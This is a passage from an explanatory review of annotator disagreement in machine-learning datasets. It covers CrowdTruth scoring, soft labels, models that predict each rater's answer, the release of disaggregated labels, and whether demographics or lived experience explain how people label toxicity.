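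When medical experts marked the relations stated in sentences, they agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences. Where they did agree, the most popular answer among non-experts matched theirs 95% of the time. Overall, the non-experts were 81% accurate and the experts 79%. Experts sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence did not state it. They were disagreeing about what a sentence said, and choosing from a list of overlapping options, so the 30% figure is not evidence that doctors disagree about medicine.

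Aroyo and Welty drew the much broader conclusion that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and closely related to consensus, but their experiment does not support it. Whether antibiotics cure typhus does not depend on how many people think they do, and an accuracy of 81% makes sense only if some answers are right. Their method requires only the weaker assumption that some sentences have more than one reasonable reading.

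### Scoring items and raters

The method, called CrowdTruth, turns raters' answers into a list of counts, or vector. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, give an example in which ten raters describe a sound with keywords. Five write "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud", so the vector is (5, 3, 2, 1, 1). The score for each keyword is its count divided by the length of the vector:

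score = count / √(5² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = count / 6.32

"Animal" scores 0.79, "dog barking" 0.47 and "walking" 0.32. Majority vote would keep only "animal", although "dog barking" describes the same sound more specifically. An item's clarity is its highest score, which equals 1 if every rater gives the same single answer. Comment A has a clarity of 1, and comments B and C both have 0.89.

Keeping varied answers makes it harder to notice raters who click at random. Aroyo and Welty use two measures to find them. One compares a rater's answers with the combined answers of everyone else, and the other is how often the rater agrees with each of the other raters. They classify a rater as low quality if that person consistently differs from the crowd and does not generally agree with anyone. They remove the least clear sentences first, so that raters are not penalised for being given difficult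 ones. In their experiments, these measures were more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality raters.

On comment B, a member of group Y would score 0.32 on the first measure, compared with 0.86 for a member of group X. But the second measure would show that each member of group Y agrees with two other people. If the panel had included only one member of group Y, that person would have agreed with nobody about comment B and could have looked careless. Dumitrache and colleagues say they aim to find outliers, not to penalise disagreement with the majority, and they check a sample of the results by hand.

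### Weak and strong perspectivism

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish two forms of perspectivism. In the weak form, developers collect several answers for each item but may still combine them into one label. In the strong form, they keep all the answers when they train or test a model.

The weak form includes much ordinary practice, such as the nine raters' majority vote or a meeting where experts discuss an item and settle on a label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, also list a "qualified majority" as a weak method. Developers collect at least 12 answers, keep the majority label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise discard the item. At the usual 5% level, 12 raters would have to split at least 10 to 2, and nine raters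 at least 8 to 1. The developer would therefore discard comments B and C. The remaining labels would be more dependable, but the dataset would lack the comments that a perspectivist most wants to study.

Cabitza and colleagues argue that a majority label can misrepresent everyone who contributed to it. In one study, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none matched the majority more than 89% of the time. This is weak evidence against voting, because if voting corrects each rater's occasional mistakes, no rater will match the majority perfectly. In a study of emotion recognition, raters matched the majority less than half the time on average, which is harder to explain by occasional mistakes.

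Basile and colleagues suggest choosing between the two forms according to how much people's judgements of a phenomenon differ. They place phenomena on a spectrum from objective to subjective, and doubt that any belong at either extreme. But agreement alone is a poor guide to which form is suitable. They cite a kappa of 0.25 among pathologists grading slides of ovarian cancer, which is lower than the nine raters' 0.33. The pathologists may have disagreed because the slides were hard to read, in which case some of them were wrong.

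Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels. These may arise because an item is ambiguous, raters are uncertain or hold different opinions, or several answers are correct. Errors, by contrast, come from causes such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the different answers cannot all be right. For example, if someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies that they are "just mad at my agent", raters could reasonably interpret the reply as a yes or a no.

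Under this definition, both groups' answers to comment B may be reasonable. The definition does not help a platform decide whether to remove the comment, and it gives no test for distinguishing variation from error in a particular case.

Perspectivism also has a narrower scope than some of its slogans suggest. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 37 works, classifies it as a form of descriptive annotation. It is therefore not meant for a company that wants raters to apply a written policy.

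### Training on soft labels

The simplest way to use several answers in training is to replace the gold label with a soft label. Comment A's soft label is 100% "toxic". Comments B and C each have a soft label of one-third "toxic" and two-thirds "not toxic".

Developers can then train a model with cross-entropy, a loss function that is also standard for gold labels. If p is the share of raters who said "toxic" and q is the model's predicted probability of "toxic", the loss for one comment is:

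L = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

With a gold label, p must be 0 or 1. For comment B, p is 0, so the loss falls as the model becomes more certain that the comment is not toxic. With the soft label, p is 1/3, and the loss is lowest when q is also 1/3.

| Predicted probability that comment B is toxic | Loss with the gold label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
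| 60% | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Training on the gold label therefore rewards confidence that the raters did not share. With the soft label, a prediction of 5% has a higher loss than one of 60%, because it assigns a very low probability to an answer that a third of the raters gave. The lowest possible loss is 0.64 rather than zero, since the nine raters disagreed and no single probability can match all their answers.

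A developer can get the same result without changing the software by putting comment B into the training data nine times, labelled "toxic" three times and "not toxic" six times. The average loss over the nine copies equals the loss with the soft label, even though Basile and colleagues classify copying as a weak method and training with a soft loss as a strong one.

Evidence that soft labels improve models is mixed. Plank reported in 2022 that training directly on uncombined answers had shown more promise for images than for language, although few studies had tested it on language. Language researchers more often used both gold and soft labels. Xu and Jurgens describe one such method, by Fornaciari and colleagues, in which a model predicts the gold label as its main task and the soft label as a second task, which makes it less overconfident about ambiguous text.

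Soft labels also don't distinguish comment B from comment C. Both are one-third "toxic", so a model that predicted both soft labels perfectly would give the same output for each, even though only one of the comments divides the two groups.

### Predicting each rater's answer

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained models to predict what each rater would say, partly because majority labels can be inconsistent when different people read similar items. If only three of the nine raters had read comment B, 19 of the 84 possible panels would have called it toxic and 65 would not. Two almost identical comments could therefore get opposite gold labels because different people read them, even if every rater was consistent.

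The experiments used the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had labelled as hate speech or not, with about three raters per post. Every method started with BERT, a language model that turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. A final layer turned those numbers into a prediction.

They compared a model trained on majority labels with three ways of predicting individual answers. The ensemble method trained a separate model for each rater. The multi-label method used one model and one final layer, with an output for each rater. The multi-task method also used one model, but gave each rater a separate final layer. In the last two methods, the loss covered only the raters who had read the post:

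L = Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

Here yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer to post i, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction of it, and ℓ is a loss such as cross-entropy. The second sum includes only raters who labelled post i, so a missing answer has no effect.

The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that were labelled hateful) with recall (the share of posts labelled hateful that the model flagged). The three new methods predicted the majority label by taking a vote among their predicted answers.

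| Method | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual answers | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The multi-task model predicted majority labels better than the model trained on them and took only about two minutes longer to train. The ensemble probably did worse because each of its models learned from only one rater's labels, and some raters had labelled far fewer posts than others.

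The multi-task model had higher precision than the model trained on majority labels (59% against 50%) but lower recall (60% against 69%). It raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the posts that most raters had called hateful. A platform mainly worried about missing hate speech might have preferred the model trained on majority labels.

Results were less clear on GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset that 82 raters had labelled for emotions. The multi-task model beat the ordinary one on only two of the six emotions tested. When Mostafazadeh Davani and her colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat the ordinary model on four, but the ranges of scores still overlapped heavily. The method needs enough answers from each rater to learn how that person judges.

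Predicting individual answers also gives an estimate of uncertainty. If a share p of the predicted answers is "toxic", their variance is p(1 − p), which runs from 0 when they all match to 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, the variance averaged 0.05 when the multi-task model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.17 when it did not. This estimate matched the raters' actual disagreement more closely than two standard uncertainty measures did. But a single-output model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find contentious comments may not need to model each rater.

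A perfect model of this kind would give comments B and C the same variance, 0.22. The comments would differ in the model's separate outputs, where all three "toxic" predictions for comment B would be for raters in group Y.

### Groups of raters and rater embeddings

A separate layer for each of 18 raters is practical, but some datasets have more than 8,000 raters, many of whom labelled only a few items. *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes grouping raters who tend to agree and training on each group's labels. The resulting models outperformed both majority-vote models and models of individual raters, and needed less computation than one model per rater. If the members of group Y agreed on enough comments, this method could put them together without any information about who they were.

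Another solution is a rater embedding, a short list of numbers that represents how one person tends to answer. The model combines the embedding of the rater, eⱼ, with that of the comment, hᵢ, and predicts the answer:

p(yᵢⱼ | hᵢ, eⱼ)

Training adjusts the model and all the embeddings together. Raters who answer similarly can end up with similar embeddings, so the model can use one rater's answer to a comment to predict the answer of a similar rater who hasn't read it. According to Xu and Jurgens, this allows the method to work with thousands of raters and few answers from each. One such method, jury learning, also lets a developer choose the kinds of rater whose votes it predicts.

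Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 120 works in January 2026. They found that researchers had moved from predicting one agreed label to predicting individual answers, then the answers of groups, and most recently the whole distribution of answers in a population. The most successful models shared information between raters while allowing them to differ. Few models accounted for the task itself, such as the wording of the instructions, which can also cause disagreement. Xu and Jurgens also warn that models may learn quirks of one dataset that do not carry over to others.

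### Releasing disaggregated labels

Other researchers can use these methods only if a dataset's creators publish the individual answers. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail. The table applies them to the nine raters.

| What the creators release | What another researcher can see |
|---|---|
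| Gold labels | Comments B and C are both "not toxic" |
| Soft labels | Both are one-third "toxic" |
| Disaggregated labels, with an anonymous identifier for each rater | Which three raters called each comment toxic |
| Disaggregated labels and information about the raters | Only group Y called comment B toxic, while members of both groups called comment C toxic |

Anonymous identifiers are useful even without information about the raters. With enough comments, a researcher could notice that the same three people regularly agreed with each other and disagreed with the other six. Soft labels cannot show this, because they do not link a person's answers across comments.

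Prabhakaran and colleagues used individual raters' labels to measure how well majority votes represented each rater. For "disgust" in GoEmotions, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Some of them may have been careless or misunderstood the task. In a separate sentiment dataset, the average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the differences within each group, and the researchers found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation.

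They recommend that dataset creators publish individual answers, include information about raters' backgrounds when they can do so responsibly, and document how they recruited raters and assigned items to them. Plank also asks for individual answers, even if creators can release them for only a small part of a dataset.

The main risk is to raters' privacy. The sentiment dataset had 1,481 raters, but only two described themselves as Middle Eastern and only one as non-binary. Prabhakaran and colleagues left such small groups out of their analysis because they had too little data. A published row that combined race, gender and age might let an acquaintance recognise one of these people and see how they had judged every item. Removing the background information reduces the risk but may not eliminate it. Cabitza and colleagues describe work in which grouping hate speech raters by their answers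 alone helped reveal social characteristics that the dataset did not include.

### How many raters, and what to ask them

A soft label based on a few answers is imprecise. If a third of a large population would call a comment toxic, the share in a random panel of three would typically differ from the true figure by about 27 percentage points. The typical difference is 16 points with nine raters and 12 with 15. These figures assume the panel is a random sample of the right population, which is often untrue of online raters.

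Dumitrache and colleagues found that the number of raters they needed depended on the task. They used seven raters to match tweets to news events, 10 to describe sounds, and 15 to label medical relations or find events in news reports. At five cents an answer, each medical sentence cost 75 cents, and all 975 sentences cost about $731. Each tweet cost 14 cents. These amounts are modest, but specialists charge far more, and Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that using many raters may be impractical in medicine.

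Developers with a fixed budget also have to decide how many answers to collect for each item. With 900 answers, they could get nine opinions on each of 100 comments or three on each of 300. The first option gives better soft labels, while the second gives the model more varied text. Modelling individual raters also requires each person to label many items. Plank hypothesises that richer labels might reduce the number of items a model needs.

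The wording of a question also affects raters' answers. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues that asked some raters whether an outfit matched a description and others whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Raters were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it had the relevant features. If a dataset keeps every answer but not the exact question, this effect could look like a difference between people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend telling raters what the labels are for, including whether a system will use them to punish anyone.

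Developers can also ask raters for more than a single label. Cabitza and colleagues recommend letting raters choose several labels, reject all of them, or say how confident they are. Dumitrache and colleagues asked raters who chose "none" to explain why, partly so that "none" would not be the quickest answer. In *From Noise to Nuance* (2025), Wan, Wang and colleagues compared 101 papers on subjective labelling with the methods of qualitative researchers, who read a text closely and revise their categories as they go. They recommend that raters add their own labels, explain their choices and describe their relevant experiences and beliefs.

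Explanations would help with comment B, because a soft label of one-third doesn't show why the groups disagreed. If group Y wrote that a word in the comment was a slur, and group X wrote that the author was joking, the developer could check whether group X recognised the word.

Answers that include explanations take longer to write and analyse. Wan and colleagues point out that paid online raters usually have little reason to explain their answers thoughtfully, and recommend rewarding them for doing so. They accept that developers who need only basic labels may find the extra work unnecessary, and think it is most justified in sensitive or safety-critical applications.

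### Objections and replies

Fleisig and colleagues support the move away from a single label but argue that perspectivists have assumptions of their own that need examining.

One disputed assumption is that a rater's demographic group explains their answers. Gender and education often predict little, and in one study of hate speech, people's social media use and their views on whether toxic content was a problem were more useful predictors. Perspectivists reasonably reply that models of individual raters learn from each person's answers and don't need information about the person's group. The criticism applies more strongly to datasets that record age, race and gender but nothing closer to the task. Fleisig and colleagues still want developers to recruit people from different backgrounds, since people deserve to be heard even when they agree with the majority.

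Quality control is a more difficult problem, because developers have traditionally used agreement to detect careless work, and perspectivists give them a reason to distrust that check. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including some items on which no reasonable person would disagree, repeating items to check whether raters answer consistently, and giving raters qualifying tasks first. These checks can remove people who click at random without removing those who hold an unpopular view. They are less useful for detecting a careful rater's mistake on a difficult item.

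Fleisig and colleagues also object that most perspectivist papers still test models against majority labels. The study of the Gab posts did so, though it also scored predictions of individual answers. A developer who trains a model on everyone's answers and then chooses the version that best matches the majority may lose the minority views again. Mostafazadeh Davani and her colleagues warn of a similar misuse, in which developers give less weight to the outputs for raters who often disagree with the majority.

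Collecting more answers from minority groups can burden them, particularly if the resulting system does not serve them any better. If group Y has half as many raters as group X, each rater in group Y would have to read twice as many comments for the two groups to give the same number of answers. Some of those comments would be abusive, and perhaps about the rater's own community. Fleisig and colleagues suggest methods that learn from less data and arrangements that let communities keep ownership of their data. They add that pressure to collect data quickly discourages researchers from the slower work of involving raters in a project's decisions.

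Their most basic criticism is that perspectivists often leave their own value judgements unstated. Raters could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Unreasonable answers about hate speech are much harder to identify. If a rater thinks that a call for violence against a minority is harmless, a developer who keeps every answer and turns them into a soft label will give that one the same weight as any other. Plank's definition excludes implausible answers, but somebody still has to decide which answers are implausible.

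Perspectivists can reply that a developer can keep an answer without endorsing it. Disaggregated labels let the developer decide later which answers to use, and let other people examine that decision or try a different one, which is impossible with only gold labels. This is a strong argument for keeping the data, but it leaves open how the developer should use them. Even if a model correctly predicted all nine answers to comment B, a majority vote of its predictions would still be "not toxic".

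Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by giving each user a model that reflects their own views. Fleisig and colleagues reply that developers would then have to decide when personalisation is appropriate, since it could reinforce misinformation a user already believes. Personalisation is also unsuitable for decisions that affect several people, such as whether a comment stays on a public page. For those decisions, they recommend stating openly whether everyone's answer counts equally or some people's answers should count for more because of their knowledge or experience.

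## The view that the question is whose labels count

Keeping every answer preserves only the views of the people a developer recruited. If all nine raters had come from group X, no method of training or aggregation could have recovered group Y's reading of comment B. Some researchers therefore treat the choice of raters as the main question. They argue that people judge a comment from a standpoint, meaning the knowledge, experience and values they bring to it, and that the model learns this standpoint from their labels. On this view, a developer who chooses the raters also chooses whose judgement the model will apply to everyone else.

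The argument rests partly on evidence that different kinds of people give different labels, and partly on the moral claim that the people a system affects should have a say in its labels. The evidence is mixed, but the moral claim does not depend on all of it.

### Crowdworkers and scholars

Snow and colleagues showed in 2008 that untrained online raters could match experts on several language tasks, and many researchers then began to treat such raters as representative of people in general. Sen, Giesel and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in *Turkers, Scholars, “Arafat” and “Peace”*. They expected it to fail on specialist subjects because the psychologist Herbert Clark had defined a cultural community as a group with shared expertise that other people lack.

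They recruited 72 scholars and 39 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The participants gave 7,921 ratings of how closely the two concepts in a pair are related, from 0 (not related) to 4 (strongly related). Fifty pairs required only general knowledge, and 150 came from biology, history and psychology.

The two groups mostly agreed on general knowledge. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.91, close to the 0.94 that Sen and colleagues estimated for people within one group. But they disagreed on a few pairs. Crowdworkers rated "Arafat" and "peace" 0.33 on average, while scholars rated the pair 2.38. Sen and colleagues could not explain the gap. Perhaps some people considered whether Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, was peaceful, while others considered whether the two topics often come up together. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only about nine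 crowdworkers rated each general pair, and this was the largest gap among the 50.

The specialist pairs produced wider differences. Here Sen and colleagues separated scholars who worked in the relevant field from those who did not.

| Ratings of specialist pairs | Crowdworkers | Scholars from other fields | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.00 | 2.42 | 2.67 |
| Share of ratings that were 0 | 18% | 9% | 4% |
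| Correlation with the experts' averages | 0.76 | 0.82 | – |
| Average difference between two people in the group | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Average difference when one person rated a pair twice | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Experts saw more connections than crowdworkers did and were more consistent with each other and with their own earlier answers. For example, crowdworkers gave the pair "sexuality" and "African history" an average rating of 0.60, while historians gave it 2.80. The historians probably knew of research that links the two, so the gap looks more like a difference in knowledge than in values. A search tool for historians should follow the historians' ratings, but one for the general public might do better with the crowdworkers' ratings.

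The choice also affected how good an algorithm appeared to be. Sen and colleagues trained and tested three algorithms on each community's ratings. On the 50 psychology pairs, the most elaborate algorithm reached a correlation of 0.67 with the crowdworkers' ratings but only 0.22 with the psychologists'. This difference fell just short of statistical significance on a standard test (p = 0.06). It was highly significant on a test that compared the predictions pair by pair, because they were closer for crowdworkers on 36 pairs and for psychologists on only 11. This was the worst case in the study, and two simpler algorithms did better on the psychologists' ratings. But a developer who built a tool for psychologists and tested it on crowdworkers' ratings would have badly overestimated how well it worked.

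Researchers had tried to compute SR(a, b), the relatedness of two concepts. Sen and colleagues recommend computing SR(a, b, community) instead, to make the point explicit.

### Raters as interchangeable workers

In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to subjective labels such as sentiment and hate speech. They observe that crowdsourcing platforms treat raters as interchangeable, and that clients often select them by quality scores rather than by knowledge or lived experience.

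Denton and colleagues argue that experience can be a form of expertise, much like a doctor's training. They cite research on Twitter images in which knowledge of local language and gang activity helped people spot signs of violence among young people in Chicago. In another study they cite, having feminist and anti-racist activists help label hate speech led to better models. The activists' expertise came from what they had done and learned, and Denton and colleagues note that people in the same demographic group do not always share the same lived experience.

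They do not think there is one correct way to assemble a panel. They advise developers to consider which communities a model will affect most, and which could suffer most if left out of the panel. They make an exception for labels meant to follow a platform's policy. Several of the same researchers later developed *CrowdWorkSheets*, a framework for documenting such decisions (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022).

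Geography complicates the choice. Smart and colleagues point out that psychologists have relied too heavily on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, whereas most people who label data for a living are in poorer countries. These raters often judge material from and about Western societies using a Western client's categories. For example, someone in Nairobi might have to decide whether an American joke about the police is offensive. The label would then combine the client's categories with a guess by someone who has never lived in the United States.

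The broadest statement of this view is *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. The trap is treating agreement as quality, which the review says usually makes a Western, white and male perspective the default. It cites a study from India in which men's ratings of how safe a street feels failed to capture the risks women experience. Another study it cites found that 42% of experiments dropped small demographic categories, and therefore minorities, while preparing the data.

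The review is weaker evidence than its number of papers suggests. Munir and colleagues grouped the papers by theme and did not combine their results statistically, so they cannot say how large these effects usually are. Their collection also leans towards research on people and work. It includes 108 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and only 18 from NeurIPS, a much larger machine learning conference to which they applied a stricter filter.

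Their case for lived experience also relies partly on accuracy. They cite a study in which people with direct experience of a subject gave more accurate labels than paid crowdworkers. This is a good reason to recruit knowledgeable people when a question has a right answer. But if both groups' answers to comment B are reasonable, accuracy gives no reason to choose one group over the other.

### Pay, rejection and guessing

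Recruiting a person does not guarantee that the dataset will record what they think. Denton and colleagues describe working conditions that give raters reasons to hide their opinions. In one survey, crowdworkers spent 18 minutes on unpaid tasks, such as looking for work, for every hour of paid work, and 94% had done work that a client rejected or did not pay for. The client keeps the labels either way. In the United States, minimum wage law does not protect these workers because they are independent contractors.

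Clients often reject work because their own instructions were unclear. Earlier fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues suggested that raters guess which answers the client wants. Munir and colleagues call this "performative alignment" and attribute it to the threat of non-payment, particularly in poorer countries.

Suppose a client pays raters five cents for each answer that matches the one it expects and nothing for the rest. A member of group Y thinks comment B is toxic but sees only a one-in-three chance that the client agrees. Answering honestly would earn this rater 1.7 cents on average, while calling the comment harmless would earn 3.3 cents. If all three members of group Y reasoned this way, the dataset would show nine raters agreeing that the comment was harmless. A developer who had deliberately recruited a mixed panel would conclude that the groups did not differ.

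Munir and colleagues do not estimate how many labels change for this reason. They recommend paying raters for their time rather than per item, involving them in writing the guidelines, and letting them refuse a project without harming their platform rating. They also want tasks that work on phones, because about 60% of potential raters in emerging economies have only a smartphone and most labelling tasks require a desktop computer.

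### Beliefs, identity and toxicity

Some of the best evidence that labels depend on the rater comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard set measuring racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

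Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. These scores account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings (the square of the correlation), and political leaning accounts for about 14%. On a five-point scale, Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 and white raters 3.59. This difference accounts for only about 1% of the variation, partly because just 13% of the raters were Black.

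The attitude scale and the rating may partly measure the same opinion, which would help explain the correlation with racist beliefs. One of the posts was a question about why there is no white history month, and somebody who believes racial inequality is a myth would probably see nothing wrong with it.

Sap and colleagues expected white raters to find the posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. In a further study with 173 raters and 571 posts, which was closer to an ordinary labelling project, they also found no effect of raters' race on ratings of these posts. Conservatives in that study rated them as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings.

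Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they call this part of their work a pilot. The result suggests that a detector may match some people's views better than others', but it is weak evidence of how much better.

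A developer who balanced a panel by race would not also balance it by belief, so two panels with identical demographics could give quite different labels to the same anti-Black posts.

### A panel for chatbot safety

Most datasets have too few raters per item to compare groups of raters reliably. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe one that has enough in *DICES Dataset*. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and asked every rater to judge every conversation. After removing 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 ratings of each conversation.

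A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

The panel disagreed more than the designers of a conventional dataset would accept, but ethnicity did not explain the disagreement in any simple way. Latino raters agreed with each other most on one measure, while white raters did on two others. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others, and add that researchers need to do more work to separate sincere differences of belief from noise.

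A larger split appeared between the panel and the company's own safety experts, who write the guidelines that raters normally follow. The expert label differed from the panel's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts may have noticed risks that the public missed, or they may have applied a stricter policy than the public would choose.

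### The ecological fallacy

Even when two groups differ on average, a person's group does not reveal how that person will answer. Assuming that it does is an example of what social scientists call the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about groups.

Suppose 100 members of each group read a new comment, and 60 in group Y and 40 in group X call it toxic. This difference is substantial, and it would probably persist if other members of the groups read the comment. Someone who predicts "toxic" for everyone in group Y and "not toxic" for everyone in group X will be wrong about 40 people in each group, or 80 of the 200. Someone who makes the same prediction for everyone will be wrong about 100, so knowing which group people belong to improves the predictions only a little.

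Now suppose that each person has already judged a similar comment, and 90% of people in each group give the same answer again. Predicting that everyone will repeat their earlier answer is wrong about only 20 people. Also taking each person's group into account does not improve the prediction, because the earlier answer is the better guide in both groups.

Comments B and C are opposite extremes, since the group predicts all nine answers for B and none for C. Whether real datasets are more like B or C is an empirical question.

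### What demographics add

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 raters in the United States. They started from the multi-task model of Mostafazadeh Davani and her colleagues, which has a separate final layer for each rater, and added a layer shared by everyone in the same demographic group. As a control, they trained models with the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random.

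The table shows how well each model predicted individual answers, measured by an F1 score averaged over the two labels. The raters in different rows read different comments, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Raters | Individual layers only | With real gender groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

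None of the differences was statistically significant, and the pattern was similar for age, education and sexual orientation. Real groups helped the model no more than random ones did. The model had about 22 answers from each rater, and it may have learned from those answers whatever it could have learned from the rater's gender.

That leaves open whether demographics help when a developer knows nothing else about a person. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with five datasets: one each on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment, plus the 350 DICES conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict individual ratings from four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an anonymous rater identifier; or all of these together.

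When the model had other answers from the same raters, adding demographics improved its predictions a little. Adding the rater identifier improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the identifier alone. When the model had no other answers from the raters, demographics gave almost no improvement over using the text alone.

Demographics helped the model with familiar raters but not with new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the dataset. If a panel has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as surely as an ID number would. The model had learned how these individual raters answered, but little about how other people with similar characteristics answer.

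This is strong evidence against assuming that four census-style categories can stand in for a person's judgement, but it covers a narrower question than whether identity matters. Other researchers, including Fleisig and colleagues in 2023, have reached conflicting results about how useful demographics are compared with rater identity. The 2023 toxicity dataset covered comments of every kind, and the 2025 study used four broad characteristics. Earlier research found the clearest differences when the content concerned the rater's own group, as when gay raters judge homophobic posts. Such items may be too rare in a general dataset to affect an average score. A model could therefore perform equally well overall with and without demographics, and still mispredict group Y's ratings on the few comments that mention group Y.

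### Small differences and majority votes

Group membership can predict an individual's label only weakly and still have a large effect on gold labels, because voting magnifies small differences between groups. In the example above, 60% of group Y and 40% of group X called a comment toxic. The table shows how often a panel drawn at random from one group would give that comment the gold label "toxic".

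| Size of panel | All from group X | All from group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 40% | 60% |
| 9 raters | 27% | 73% |
| 101 raters | 2% | 98% |

A person's demographic group is a poor guide to their answer, but the make-up of a large panel almost decides the result. Munir and colleagues cite a real case from jury learning in which changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. Orlikowski and colleagues did not test the effect of a panel's make-up, and they say in the 2023 study that their results do not cover combined labels. Their findings are a reason not to guess a person's answer from demographics, but they do not show that a developer can ignore who is on the panel.

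### Prediction and legitimacy

Even if the make-up of a panel had no effect on the labels, people might still have a right to be on it. Gender is usually a poor guide to how a particular person will vote, but that would not justify letting only men vote. People have a claim to take part in decisions that bind them, even if someone else could have predicted their answer.

A moderation model trained on labels determines which comments thousands of people can post or have to read, although the labels do not bind people as laws do. This influence is the best argument for Denton and colleagues' advice to start from the communities that a model will affect. The argument does not require evidence that members of a community think alike.

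The claim is hard to apply when a decision affects people on opposing sides. If comment B insults group Y, the group's members are worse off when a platform leaves it up, and the comment's author is worse off when the platform takes it down. The claim doesn't specify how many places each side should have.

Representation and protection can also conflict. Sap and colleagues urge developers to consider everyone a system might affect and to build technology that shifts power to the targets of oppression. But a panel that mirrored the American public would include people with racist beliefs, who would tend to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive. Some dataset creators have chosen raters with liberal views. That may be defensible for a dataset meant to detect racism, but the creators are then deciding which beliefs should count, and users of the dataset need to know this.

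Raters also do not represent their group in the political sense. Nobody in group Y elected the three members on the panel, and other members may disagree with them. Reporting their answers as "what group Y thinks" would repeat the ecological fallacy in reverse, by drawing a conclusion about a group from a few individuals. Munir and colleagues object to demographic categories partly because such categories hide differences between people in this way. They would rather collect accounts of people's experience and let community experts veto machine-produced labels. Somebody would still have to choose the experts, and members of a community disagree about who speaks for it.

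Developers still need demographic records to find out whether the panel left a community out altogether, but these records are a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

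## How to tell rater error from real difference

Even well-chosen raters from any group can make mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, and a developer who keeps every answer also keeps the mistakes. The Dawid-Skene model has the opposite problem, because it treats every departure from the estimated true label as an error. A developer has to work out how much of a disagreement comes from mistakes, how much from an ambiguous item, and how much from lasting differences between people. A single answer from each rater is rarely enough to tell, so researchers have asked raters for more, such as a reason for the answer, a second judgement weeks later, or a discussion with someone who disagrees.

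### Sources of variation in a label

Chew and colleagues take their model from survey research. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours in one survey and four in the next. The true figure has not changed, so the difference between the two reports is measurement error. A survey that asks each person more than once can separate this kind of error from real differences between people.

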